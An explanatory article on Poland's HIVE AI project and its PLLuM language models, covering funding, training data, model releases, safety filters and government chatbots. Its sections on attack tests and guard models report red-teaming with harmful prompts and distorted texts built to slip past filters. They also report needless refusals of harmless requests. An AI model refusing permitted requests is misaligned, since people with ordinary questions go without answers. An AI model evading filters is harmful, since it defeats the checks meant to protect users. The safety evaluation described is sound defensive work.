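# HIVE AI: NASK and the continuation of Poland's PLLuM language models

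## What NASK, PLLuM and HIVE AI are

HIVE AI is a Polish public project that develops language models and introduces them into government services. NASK, a state research institute, leads its consortium of eight research centres and public IT institutions, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs finances the project. It continues PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model), a 2024 research project that gave the models their name. The models' most visible use is a chatbot in mObywatel, the government's mobile app for identity documents and public services.

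### Language models, parameters and open weights

A language model is a computer program that predicts text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens it already has. It then picks one, appends it and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Parameters are the numbers that the model uses in this calculation. Developers set them through training, in which a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first PLLuM models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters. A larger model can usually do more, but it needs more memory and computing time. A design called a mixture of experts saves computing time by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. PLLuM-8x7B,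 for example, uses 13 billion at a time, according to *Cześć, jestem PLLuM*, a set of slides from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji). Agnieszka Karlińska, the NASK researcher who heads HIVE AI, said in an interview with Research in Poland (2025) that such lighter models could run even in smaller government offices.

"Weights" is another word for a model's parameters. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes the parameters as files, so other people can run the model on their own machines or train it further. An office that has downloaded a model can keep its documents in the building instead of sending text to a supplier's servers, as users of a closed commercial chatbot do. The developer may still keep the training data private, and a licence may restrict how people use the files. The ministry publishes the PLLuM models on Hugging Face, a website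 for sharing AI models, and some versions carry a licence that rules out commercial use.

### NASK

NASK (Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, or Research and Academic Computer Network) is a state research institute in Warsaw, supervised by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Most of its public work concerns cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 20 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026) officially lists the grants that the ministry awarded in 2025. NASK received PLN 164 million to operate OSE, the national internet network for schools, PLN 50.2 million for a mobile communications system that handles classified information at the lowest level of secrecy, PLN 32.9 million for an electronic document system for public offices, and PLN 18.2 million to monitor and counter disinformation. The HIVE AI grant, which NASK shared with six other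 institutions, was PLN 18.5 million, about 1.3 per cent of the targeted grant money on the list.

Language models are a small part of what NASK does for the state, and it became involved in them through its security work. Szymon Łukasik directs its research centre for AI safety. In NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025), he described the institute's main contribution to the 2024 project as checking the models' answers, including whether a model would refuse to explain how to build a bomb. NASK already had staff with experience of harmful online content, including lawyers and programmers.

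### PLLuM, 2024

The ministry commissioned PLLuM from six institutions. Wrocław University of Science and Technology led the consortium. The other members were NASK, the Institute of Computer Science and the Institute of Slavic Studies of the Polish Academy of Sciences, the National Information Processing Institute (OPI) and the University of Łódź. Their grant was PLN 14,504,392, according to the equivalent list for 2024, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 16 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026). Under the grant's title, the consortium was to develop an open model for the public sector and the economy, and a Polish-speaking assistant for people dealing with public offices.

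The project ran from 22 January to 31 December 2024. The team began collecting text in February, trained the models between June and September, fine-tuned them in October and optimised them in November. Karlińska told Research in Poland that it was hard to find enough Polish text that the consortium could lawfully use. The team negotiated licences with publishers and checked the terms of public sources one by one. Writing example questions and answers by hand also took several months because the team had to work out its own method, as foreign developers rarely disclose theirs.

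The consortium had planned a public release for December 2024 but released the models and a free chatbot in late February 2025. There were 18 models because the team had built six, differing in size and licence, and published each in three versions. One version only continues text, one follows instructions, and one has had further training for conversation.

### The handover to HIVE AI

HIVE AI formally began on 20 February 2025, four days before NASK announced the public launch of PLLuM. The PLLuM research project had ended in December 2024, and HIVE AI took over the models after a break of about seven weeks. The models, the chatbot and the publicity kept the PLLuM name, which probably explains much of the mistaken belief that the PLLuM project lasted through 2025 and HIVE AI began in 2026.

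When the ministry changed the name, it also made NASK the leader in place of Wrocław University of Science and Technology, which remained a member. *Polish LLMs*, a web page by Cyfronet, the Kraków computing centre in the consortium, still lists Wrocław as the leader of HIVE AI. This seems to be left over from the 2024 arrangement, since the ministry's slides, NASK's announcements and OPI PIB's *HIVE AI* all name NASK.

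All six original members stayed and two joined. The Central IT Centre (COI), a public body that builds software for the government, is responsible for adding the models to mObywatel and making them available to officials. Cyfronet, which is part of the AGH University of Krakow, supplies computing power, mainly from its Helios supercomputer. Its staff also acquire, clean and evaluate training data, according to Cyfronet's *HIVE AI*. Cyfronet also helps train Bielik, a separate family of Polish models that it develops with the SpeakLeash Foundation.

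NASK coordinates HIVE AI, and Karlińska runs the project from NASK's AI safety centre. NASK, OPI and Cyfronet do not specify on their project pages what each of the other five members does. All five had already spent a year building the first models. NASK says the joint team is made up of computer scientists, linguists, lawyers, sociologists and security specialists.

In NASK's *Development and pilot implementation of large language models in Polish public administration*, the institute presents HIVE AI as a move from research to implementation. The grant covered four work packages, which NASK's *Supporting Public Administration* describes in more detail:

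1. Data. The consortium collects new text, above all administrative documents and material that is not publicly available. It also writes sample instructions with model answers, and compares better and worse answers to the same question.
2. Training. It adds models of various sizes to the PLLuM family. Some are for general use with an emphasis on administration, while others answer from documents that a search system has found for them.
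3. Security and evaluation. It builds tests for government uses, filters for what goes into and comes out of a model, and ways of correcting the output.
4. Pilots. It prepares the mObywatel chatbot and tries out virtual assistants in public institutions, beginning with the ministry itself. OPI's description of the project adds a pilot in a municipal or provincial office.

The first three packages largely repeat the work of 2024 with new data. The fourth is the main change, and it explains why COI joined, since none of the original six members was responsible for running mObywatel.

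The ministry owns the results of the consortium's work and oversees the models' development, as Research in Poland and Radio Kielce reported at the launch. It publishes the models from its own Hugging Face account. It also funds the project, is one of its first users, and supervises the institute that leads the consortium.

### What the 2025 grant was worth

NASK and OPI both put the budget of HIVE AI at PLN 18,983,055 for 20 February to 31 December 2025. Ministers usually round this to 19 million. Adding the previous year's 14.5 million brings the total to PLN 33.5 million, the figure that Standerski (2026), a secretary of state at the ministry, gave parliament in January 2026.

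The Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's official list for 2025 records a grant of PLN 18,456,638.75 to seven members, without COI. This is PLN 526,416.25 less than the sum that NASK and OPI publish. COI's share may account for the difference, but the ministry does not explain it. Cyfronet gives PLN 18,076,638.75 as both the funding and the total value of the task, and dates the agreement to 25 March 2025. Its figure is exactly PLN 380,000 below the ministry's, and such a round difference suggests that the parties raised the grant after signing the agreement. The PLN 18.98 million is best read as the project's budget, and the PLN 18.46 million as the grant that the ministry has formally reported.

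The agreement was signed almost five weeks after the project's official start, which was common at the ministry. The Supreme Audit Office (NIK) examined eight of the ministry's 66 grant agreements for 2025 and found that in six cases the ministry had refunded some spending from before the signature. NIK's *Wykonanie budżetu państwa w 2025 r. w części 27* (2026) warns that this practice carries a legal risk, given how the courts have ruled, although the auditors' overall verdict on the ministry's budget was positive. Their account of the year's spending does not mention HIVE AI.

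### After the grant ended

Work continued after 31 December 2025, and the HIVE AI name stayed in use for at least a while. On 19 January 2026 Łukasik and Karlińska presented new models at NASK's office. NASK's *Another event in the “Breakfast with PLLuM” series* (2026) announced the event as part of the HIVE AI project and as a report on work within the consortium. The event alone is little evidence of continued funding, since a project can present its results after its money has run out. Later reports are better evidence of continued development. In August 2026 NASK was building a model that can interpret images, and Tokarz (2026), in *KPRM i Senat wkraczają w świat algorytmów*, reported new tests of PLLuM in the Prime Minister's Chancellery and the Senate. NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, said in Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026) that the image model was almost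 finished and that he expected its release by the end of the year.

It is not clear from the public record who paid for this, or how much. In the January reply to parliament, Standerski promised that the ministry would continue to support research at NASK, COI and IDEAS, a state AI research institute, over the next 24 months. He said IDEAS had received PLN 20 million in 2025 and would get more in each following year, but he gave no figure for PLLuM beyond 2025. In a second reply, on 1 April 2026, Standerski (2026) listed PLLuM among the projects the state is developing and mentioned new agreements with local governments, but again named no grant. He wrote that financial decisions under the national AI policy, then still a draft, would follow once the government had adopted it.

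The official grant lists cannot yet provide the missing information. The ministry draws up each list after the year has ended, so the 2026 list is not due before 2027 and may well be late. NIK criticised the ministry for failing to publish a list during 2025, and found that the 2023 list had appeared only in April 2026. NIK's audit covers the 2025 budget and does not provide the information either.

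None of these documents shows whether the ministry extended the HIVE AI grant or awarded a new one, or under what name, for what sum or with which members. NASK may not have needed a separate grant for its own part of the work. It received a general subsidy of PLN 38.7 million from the ministry in 2025, as well as smaller grants for related tasks, such as a study of what officials need from AI. Such funding could support a team at NASK, but it would not obviously pay the universities and academy institutes. It is therefore unclear how far the consortium of eight still works together, although NASK's undated web page *Advancing Polish language models* describes it in the present tense.

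### NASK's computing cluster

NASK, which leads HIVE AI, depended on a partner for computing power when the project began, but has since acquired a large machine of its own. WBJ's *NASK launches first supercomputer for AI calculations* reports the ministry's announcement of a PLN 30 million system for training AI models, analysing large data sets and testing new tools. NASK also intends to use it for biometrics and for detecting unusual network traffic, so work on the language models will have to share it with the institute's security work. The money probably came from a PLN 30,979,252 grant for the "expansion of the AI applications laboratory", which the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji awarded to NASK in 2025. The amounts are close, but the ministry's list does not describe the equipment.

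If that is right, the ministry spent more on this one installation than on the whole of HIVE AI in the same year. Cyfronet was already using Helios to train both PLLuM and Bielik, so the announcement's description of the installation as Poland's first AI supercomputer is hard to accept in any broad sense. Kraków is also due to have far greater capacity. The government and the European Union are building two "AI factories", supercomputing centres with support services for companies and researchers, one at Cyfronet and one in Poznań. Standerski said the two would together cost EUR 170 million and open in 2027.

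## How the PLLuM models are built and secured

The developers make a PLLuM model by further training a foreign model with open weights. They train it first on a large collection of mostly Polish text, then on example requests with good answers, and finally on people's choices between better and worse answers. A separate filter can check what users type and what the model writes back. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original consortium did this in 2024. HIVE AI has kept the training sequence but changed much of the data.

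### Collecting text

The team turned web pages, books, transcripts and official documents into files of clean text in which each document has a record of its source and licence. Its software removed text in the wrong language, garbled scans and duplicates, looking first for exact copies, then for documents that largely overlapped, and then for lines such as page footers that recurred across many documents. The team also trained a program on documents labelled by hand to separate good text from bad. The program matched the human labels in 96 per cent of a held-out sample.

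The Polish collection is usually said to contain 140 billion tokens. Kocoń and colleagues count 390 million documents and 139.9 billion tokens in the whole collection, but their breakdowns of the text left after cleaning and deduplication add up to only 63.2 billion. Some of the confusion comes from the word "token". In these tables it means about seven characters, roughly a Polish word and the space after it, while the models split a Polish word into two to four tokens. If the 63.2 billion are words, they would make about 138 billion tokens with the team's own Polish tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and 270 billion with the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a model from the US company Meta. Nearly 99 per cent of this text came from the internet, and about 9 per cent concerned law.

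The team added English text, mainly from the public RedPajama collection, and smaller amounts of Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Russian and Belarusian text. It left out texts that it considered biased or propagandistic, particularly from Russia and Belarus, but kept translated Polish texts that present Polish historical and political views. The collection therefore leans towards a Polish view of the region by design. HIVE AI says its newest models are trained only on Polish and English.

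### Copyright and the two kinds of model

The PLLuM models fall into two groups because of copyright law. According to a legal analysis that NASK commissioned for the 2024 project, researchers could copy published works for research if they worked in a closed group and without commercial gain. A model for public release needed text with a clearer legal status: laws and official documents, works whose copyright had expired, and works with a suitable licence or the owner's consent. Text collected under the research exception needed new permission before it could be used in an open model. The consortium approached more than 50 publishers, associations and institutions for licences.

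The nc models use the whole collection and the open models use a small part of it, but published figures for the size of that part differ. NASK has said about 30 billion tokens. Kocoń and colleagues give 30 billion in one place and 8 billion in another, and their table of the corpus shows 5 billion. The 5 billion is probably another count of words rather than tokens, equal to some 16 to 21 billion tokens with the foreign models' tokenizers. That would fit *PLLuM*, the model card (the description published with a model) for an August 2025 release on CYFRAGOVPL, the ministry's Hugging Face account. The card puts the training text at about 18 billion tokens, 17 billion of them Polish, but also states that 28 billion were available for open models.

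HIVE AI's *PLLuM* puts the legally safe collection for the newest models at about 6.7 billion, apparently in words. That would be 21 to 29 billion tokens, so the collection probably grew during 2025. By any of these counts, it is still a fraction of the nc models' training data.

Poland has amended its copyright act since the first analysis, and HIVE AI now relies on the new rules. The August 2025 collection includes web text that falls under the exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated copying and analysis of works. EU law provides one exception for research institutions and another for everyone else, but copyright owners can opt out of the second. Ringier Axel Springer Polska, a large publisher, forbids training AI on its websites without its consent.

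HIVE AI has also tightened access to the nc models. Anyone could use the 2024 versions for non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence. The model card for the July 2025 version, CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM-12b-nc-base-2507*, restricts use to universities, research institutes, heritage institutions and similar bodies named in the copyright act. Applicants must give their name and affiliation, and HIVE AI can refuse them. Ministries and town halls are not on the list, so the models trained on the most Polish text are of little direct use to the offices HIVE AI is meant to serve.

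The separation between the two collections may have failed once. Kocoń and colleagues list an nc base model as the parent of PLLuM-8x7B-instruct, which the ministry released under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Other entries in the same row are question marks, so this may be an error in an unfinished table. If the entry is correct, the training data for an open model included text cleared only for research.

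### Continued pretraining

In this stage, the developers train a foreign base model to predict the Polish collection token by token. This produces the base version of a PLLuM model, which only continues text.

The 2024 team also trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, to avoid relying on a foreign one. Its tokenizer, made for Polish, used an average of 2.19 tokens per Polish word, compared with 3.14 for the tokenizer of Mistral 7B, a French model. Fewer tokens mean less computing for the same text. The model wrote grammatical Polish, but it often made things up and did much worse on tests than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training text, since leading models train on trillions of tokens.

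As a compromise, the team added Polish tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1. This cut the average from 4.27 tokens per Polish word to 3.30 and left English unaffected, but the altered models performed worse than those with the original vocabulary. The comparison was uneven because the altered models were trained on at most 5.6 per cent of the text, and the team had no time to repeat the experiment with all of it. Training a model on the same text several times did not make up for the shortage either. In a separate experiment, the team compared versions after one, two, three and four passes through the open collection, and the version after one pass did best.

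The team therefore adapted existing models. It finished most of the open ones with a phase called annealing, in which the model trains on about 500 million tokens of selected text while the adjustments to its parameters shrink. This text included example instructions and questions that another model had written from Polish Wikipedia. Kocoń and colleagues report that annealing greatly improved test results, but give no scores. The open 12B model went through this phase and the nc 12B model apparently did not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra text.

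### Instruction tuning

Next, the developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers to produce an "instruct" model that does what a user asks. The 2024 set had 77,574 examples. People wrote or adapted 38,106 of them, including more than 3,500 conversations with an average of 12 turns. The team converted another 33,789 from existing research data, for example by turning a review labelled "positive" into a question about the reviewer's opinion. Other language models generated the remaining 5,679.

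The team kept that last group to 7 per cent because a model that learns from another model can pick up its biases and mistakes, and because it wanted natural Polish. When native speakers tested the models, they found emails in correct Polish whose openings and endings were literal translations of stock English phrases. Examples written by people are meant to prevent this.

Some of the synthetic examples prepared the models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and the model answers from them. The team took pages from the government's website and generated questions answerable from those pages, along with misleading and irrelevant ones. Llama 3.3 generated the answers, and a program that checks citations helped the team discard the answers with the weakest support. The models also learned to respond with a fixed sentence when the documents do not contain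 the answer.

HIVE AI has roughly doubled the instruction set. For the newest models it lists about 70,000 handwritten instructions, 33,000 converted ones, 15,000 for working from documents, and 45,000 synthetic ones from Mixtral 8x22B and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. The synthetic share has risen from 7 per cent to at least 28 per cent, so the project depends much more on its checks of that data. HIVE AI has people review synthetic data and also uses logs of real chats, from which it can learn what users ask for. The model card does not describe the review or give the number of chats.

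### Preference training

An instruct model can follow a request and still give a rude, biased or dangerous answer. To correct this, the developers ask people to choose among several answers to the same prompt, then train the model on those choices to produce a "chat" model.

In the main task, annotators ranked four answers by correctness and helpfulness, and used criteria such as safety and fairness to break ties. If all four were poor, they wrote a better one. The team then turned each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Four ranked answers give up to six pairs, or up to ten if the annotator adds a fifth. Only trained staff at NASK handled sensitive prompts.

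Kocoń and colleagues advertise 100,000 preference items, but the version of the data set they describe in detail has 57,374 pairs. Almost all of these pairs come from 8,757 rankings, so the number of separate human judgements is much smaller than either figure. HIVE AI used about 60,000 pairs for the newest models, so the preference data has hardly grown.

The team trained the final models with ORPO, a method that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely in a single step. Models trained with added English preference data picked up unnatural phrasing, and Polish data alone gave the best results. In an evaluation with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the 12B nc chat model's answers were at least as safe as a reference answer for 98 per cent of prompts. They were at least as factually accurate for only 76 per cent, against 88 per cent for a Bielik model with 11 billion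 parameters. The judge agreed with human raters on accuracy 78 per cent of the time, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Releases since 2025

HIVE AI has released models in three rounds.

| Release | Models | Foreign base model | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 12B nc: base, instruct and chat | Mistral Nemo | Up to 150 billion tokens | PLLuM licences, for research and heritage bodies only |
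| August 2025 | 8B, 12B and 70B base; 70B instruct and chat | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Mistral Nemo (12B) | About 18 billion tokens | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Apache 2.0 (12B) |
| May 2026 | 4B, 8B and 12B in three versions each; 70B instruct and chat | Gemma 3 (4B), Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Mistral Nemo (12B) | About 6.7 billion words | Apache 2.0 (4B, 12B), Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) |

The newest PLLuM models are built on foreign base models, according to listings by Featherless, a company that hosts open models. *PLLuM-4B-base-2512* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 as the base of the smallest model. *PLLuM-12B-instruct-2512* (2026), *Llama-PLLuM-8B-chat-2512* (2026) and *Llama-PLLuM-70B-chat-2512* (2025) list the same Mistral and Llama base models that the Polish developers used in 2024. HIVE AI has not updated the 8x7B mixture-of-experts model.

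The "2512" in these names stands for December 2025, when HIVE AI made the models. AIAL's *PLLuM 2512 Base*, an entry in a register of training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, gives 21 May 2026 as the 12B model's publication date. Featherless gives dates between December 2025 and February 2026, so some of the files may have been online for months before the announcement.

NASK's image model is a separate project. Its training set has 30 million images, and a test called PoVisLE contains 1,117 photographs with 2,366 questions about them. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs had 37 models on Hugging Face in June 2026, but these were all either the 2024 models or from the three rounds above, so the image model was not among them. By early December there was still no public sign of its release.

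### The output filter

The 2024 project also built a filter that checks each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user does. One component replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders. Others look for banned expressions, and three small classifiers detect harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. If the filter finds a problem in a finished answer, it can have the model rewrite the answer and then check the new version. When an answer is displayed as the model writes it, the user may already have read the beginning, so the filter can only stop the rest and show a refusal.

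The precision of such a classifier is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The classifier for harmful content reached an F1 of 0.92. For verbal aggression, Kocoń and colleagues report an F1 of 0.76, but their precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.68 give 0.66, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

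The whole filter was tested on 1,600 items from an independent ethics board, 1,000 of which it was supposed to block. It was right in 94 per cent of cases, and its recall was 92 per cent on prompts designed to get around it. The filter runs outside the model, so an office that downloads only the model's weights does not get this protection.

### Attack tests

A model should also be able to refuse harmful requests without a filter. Kocoń and colleagues sent the models 18,656 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of danger and 10 styles of attack, and counted how often the answer was unsafe. They also sent 9,724 harmless prompts and counted unnecessary refusals. The table compares the PLLuM models with the foreign instruct models from the same families.

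| Model | Unsafe answers: foreign instruct | Unsafe answers: PLLuM instruct | Unsafe answers: PLLuM chat | Needless refusals: foreign instruct | Needless refusals: PLLuM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.7% | 78.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| 12B nc | 21.9% | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 8x7B nc | 31.9% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| 70B | 22.3% | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The PLLuM instruct models did far worse than the foreign ones. The Polish team had started from base models, which had not been trained to refuse anything, and instruction tuning did not change this. Preference training then reduced unsafe answers to about 1 per cent, but it also made the models refuse between 3 and 9 per cent of harmless requests. This is a real problem for a public office, since someone with an ordinary question may get no answer.

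The 1 per cent figure is probably optimistic. NASK researchers worked on both the preference data and the test method, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. The judge was Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful text, which does not officially support Polish. The results also apply only to the 2024 models. The difference between the instruct and chat versions still matters because the ministry publishes both, and in June 2026 the newest 8B, 12B and 70B instruct models had more downloads than their chat counterparts.

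### PL-Guard and Bielik Guard

NASK has also worked on guard models, separate classifiers that decide whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 7,000 Polish texts, mostly answers from language models. They set aside 900 as a test set, with 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of harm and 200 safe ones. Three people labelled the first 100 texts independently and agreed closely, so a single person labelled each of the rest. A second version of the test contains the same texts with typing errors, missing Polish accents and similar distortions, which people can use to get past a filter.

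The researchers then trained three models to tell safe text from unsafe text: Llama Guard, PLLuM 8B and HerBERT, a Polish text classifier with only 124 million parameters. With all the available training data, each had an F1 score of about 0.93 or 0.94 on the clean test. On the distorted texts, Llama Guard fell to 0.81 and PLLuM to 0.75, while HerBERT scored 0.88. HerBERT's score on the distorted texts rose to 0.91 when it was trained only on NASK's hand-labelled texts, without the translated English data. A small classifier also needs much less computing power to check every message, and NASK released the HerBERT version.

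More than three quarters of the texts in this test are harmful, whereas most real users ask harmless questions. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared NASK's guard with their own model of the same name on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users. Their model comes from the community behind the Bielik models and was trained on 6,885 texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. NASK's guard flagged 6.87 per cent of the prompts with a precision of 31.55 per cent, and the smaller version of Bielik Guard flagged 2.83 per cent with a precision of 77.65 per cent. Each correctly flagged about 65 prompts, but NASK's guard raised about 141 false alarms and Bielik Guard 19.

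The comparison favours Bielik Guard in some ways. Bielik Guard's developers ran the comparison and judged each guard by its own definition of harm, which covers five categories for Bielik Guard and 14 for NASK's guard. They checked only prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts that every guard missed is unknown. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the same version of Bielik Guard caught only 56 per cent. Its developers accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, because they expect users to switch off a filter that interrupts them too often.

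## The assistants for citizens and officials

The government uses PLLuM in two assistants. One answers the public's questions in the mObywatel app. The other helps officials search the law, compare and summarise documents, and remove personal data from them. For questions about services and law, both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so the model answers from official texts that a search system finds.

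### From question to answer

A language model's parameters do not change when a ministry changes a fee or a form. With RAG, developers can update the documents the model draws on without retraining the model. The 2024 consortium used the 70B PLLuM model to build a prototype of this kind for public administration questions, such as how to renew a passport. Kocoń and colleagues describe its parts.

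1. The developers have already prepared a knowledge base. They took 1,943 articles from three government websites and cut them into 8,880 passages of up to 5,000 characters. Their program cuts at headings, so a section on passport fees, for example, would normally stay in one piece. It merges short sections, splits long ones at their subheadings, and copies the start of the article into every passage so that the subject remains clear.
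2. Two search methods go through the passages. BM25 ranks them by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, so "passport" counts for more than "how". The other method, bge-m3, turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close. It can find a passage about applying for a new passport even if the word "renew" is not in it.
3. A third program, called a reranker, compares the question with each passage that the two searches found and puts them all in one order.
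4. The system gives the model the question and up to five passages. In the consortium's tests, the prompt told the model to use only these documents, to cite them by number, and to decline if the answer was not there. The team kept the passages short enough for five to fit within the 16,384 tokens that the first models could handle.
5. The model writes its answer and adds the numbers of the passages it used.

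The method can still fail. If the passport article is out of date, the answer will be wrong even though the citation is correct. If the search misses the article, the model should decline to answer, but it may make something up. It can also misread the right passage.

### Tests of the prototype

To test the search, the team wrote 1,000 questions and matched each one to the government article that answers it. It scored the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the first ten. BM25, the older word-matching method, scored 75.3, slightly better than the neural bge-m3 at 74.1. Combining the two and adding the reranker raised the score to 85.9. The right passage was among the first five for 94.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 94.0 per cent when the team split the articles with a standard program.

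For about one question in 20, then, the model would not have received the passage it needed. The training data included about 96,000 questions with documents and answers, and the team left the relevant passage out of about 5 per cent of them to prepare its models for this situation. It also added about 24,000 questions on unrelated subjects for the model to decline.

The team then tested the answers separately from the search. It gave each model 100 questions with five passages and used fixed rules to check the replies. In one question, two sisters had spent PLN 4,000 and PLN 1,000 on a funeral and wanted to know how much of the funeral allowance each would get. The answer had to contain the sums 3,200 and 800 and cite the right page. In another, the user asked for a joke about an official who issues building permits, and the model was supposed to decline.

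| Model | Score on the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 |
| PLLuM 70B | 89.7 |
| PLLuM 8B | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 |

Polish training seems to have helped the small model most, which scored 20 points higher than Meta's own version. The evidence for the large model is mixed. In a second test, another language model compared answers to 110 new questions with answers written by people, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.3 to PLLuM 70B's 87.6. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to Llama copying a lot of text from the documents, some of it unnecessary. The consortium wrote both tests and found that some of its unreleased models were too closely fitted to the first.

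PLLuM 70B declined 92 per cent of the questions it was supposed to decline. These included requests for jokes, which are easier to recognise as questions to decline than a passport question whose answer is missing from the passages. The figure is therefore a weak guide to how often the model would make up an answer after a failed search.

The consortium also worked with five provincial offices, in Olsztyn, Kielce, Poznań, Kraków and Warsaw. The offices' staff supplied examples of questions from foreigners and chose people to test the assistant. The government also tried PLLuM in mObywatel. Kocoń and colleagues call the first user tests promising but give no results.

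### The mObywatel assistant

The government planned to add the assistant to the app at the end of 2025, according to an interviewee in Rzeczpospolita's *Digitisation of public services in Poland accelerates rapidly*. The exact launch date is unclear, but the assistant was available by about May 2026, since OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), a catalogue entry dated 20 July, covers its first two months of use.

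Users open a chat from an icon in the corner of the app and can ask up to ten questions in one conversation. According to Dobreprogramy's *Asystent AI w mObywatelu* (2026), the assistant draws on the app's help pages, descriptions of services on gov.pl, the websites of the ministries and the president, and a government safety guide. It may ask the user to clarify a question. It shows the source under each answer and can link to the relevant service or document, but users still have to make any application themselves, such as for a passport renewal. The developers hope to add form-filling and a voice interface.

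The assistant does not give opinions or advice that requires judgement, and it is meant to answer only from official documents. The OECD entry names PLLuM as the assistant's model, while Dobreprogramy mentions "large language models, including" PLLuM, so the system may also use others. Neither source specifies which PLLuM version the app uses.

To protect personal data, the system does not link conversations to users, and it puts every message through several steps that remove identifying information. The team runs the models on infrastructure it manages, so no outside model supplier receives the conversations. The app still advises people not to enter personal data. This is sensible, because automatic removal can miss things and the project's analysts read some of the conversations that users have rated.

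Tokarz reported that by 24 August 2026 the assistant had handled more than 1.17 million messages in 730,000 conversations, mostly about identity cards, passports and vehicle registration. The average was 1.6 messages per conversation, so most people asked only one or two questions. The OECD entry lists 600,000 uses in the first two months but does not define a use. Use fell sharply after the launch if the entry is counting conversations, but may not have fallen if it is counting messages.

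The only public figures on the quality of the answers are users' ratings. Of the answers that users rated, 62 per cent received a positive vote and 38 per cent a negative one. Users were less satisfied with whole conversations, with 44 per cent of the ratings good or very good and 44 per cent bad or very bad. The entry appears to come from the project team, which had little reason to understate the assistant's quality.

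These ratings do not measure accuracy, since a user may mark down a correct answer because the procedure is inconvenient, or approve a wrong one because it sounds convincing. The entry also does not give the number of votes, and annoyed users may be more likely to vote. Even so, an even split between good and bad ratings is a poor result for a service meant to make public offices easier to deal with. The ministry does not seem to have published an accuracy rate or a list of known errors.

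The source material is one likely cause of bad answers. The project team found that official instructions were sometimes out of date and almost never in a consistent format that suited a language model, so it limited the assistant to sources that the Ministry of Digital Affairs controls. Dobreprogramy's longer list from September may mean that the team has since added sources. A narrow range of sources reduces the risk of wrong answers but leaves the assistant unable to help with many of the matters people bring to public offices.

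### The officials' assistant

Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji expected to put the officials' assistant into use in 2025, according to slides it prepared in the middle of that year. The pilot at the ministry began in July 2026, at least six months late.

The basic version answers questions much as the mObywatel assistant does. The advanced version is a legal assistant, which finds the relevant law and writes a note with its sources. In Rzeczpospolita's *Urzędnicy dostaną asystenta prawnego opartego na sztucznej inteligencji PLLuM* (2026), Standerski, the secretary of state, gave the example of an official asking whether Poland can enter a same-sex couple's foreign marriage certificate in its own register. In this example, the assistant cites a regulation that came into force the day before and rulings by the Supreme Administrative Court and the EU's Court of Justice. NASK also plans to connect the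 assistant to databases of court rulings and to the findings of state auditors.

In September NASK told the newspaper that it had completed two stages of testing and that four modules were ready for use, as Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent prawny coraz bliżej urzędów* (2026) reported:

- legal search and analysis;
- comparison of two versions of a document;
- summaries;
- anonymisation, which removes personal data from a document.

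NASK planned to add an editing assistant the same month and, by the end of the year, a module that drafts letters in repetitive cases. The module is meant to work inside EZD PUW and EZD RP, the systems that public offices use to manage documents.

In earlier tests, the anonymisation module removed every date from a document, including the date of issue, which should stay. NASK said that its September release had made the module much more accurate and better at taking account of context, but gave no figures. An official can easily spot and restore a missing date. A name that the module fails to remove is a more serious problem, because it might go unnoticed until after the office publishes the document. NASK has not said how often the module misses names.

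Reports differ on how far the assistant had spread by the end of the summer. On 24 August, Tokarz wrote that tests had just begun in the Prime Minister's Chancellery, the Senate and the Prokuratoria Generalna, the office that represents the State Treasury in legal cases. The same day, Rzeczpospolita said the assistant was still to be introduced at the Chancellery and the Prokuratoria. Five weeks later, NASK said the Prokuratoria would get it "in the coming weeks", which suggests that Tokarz's account was premature, at least for that office.

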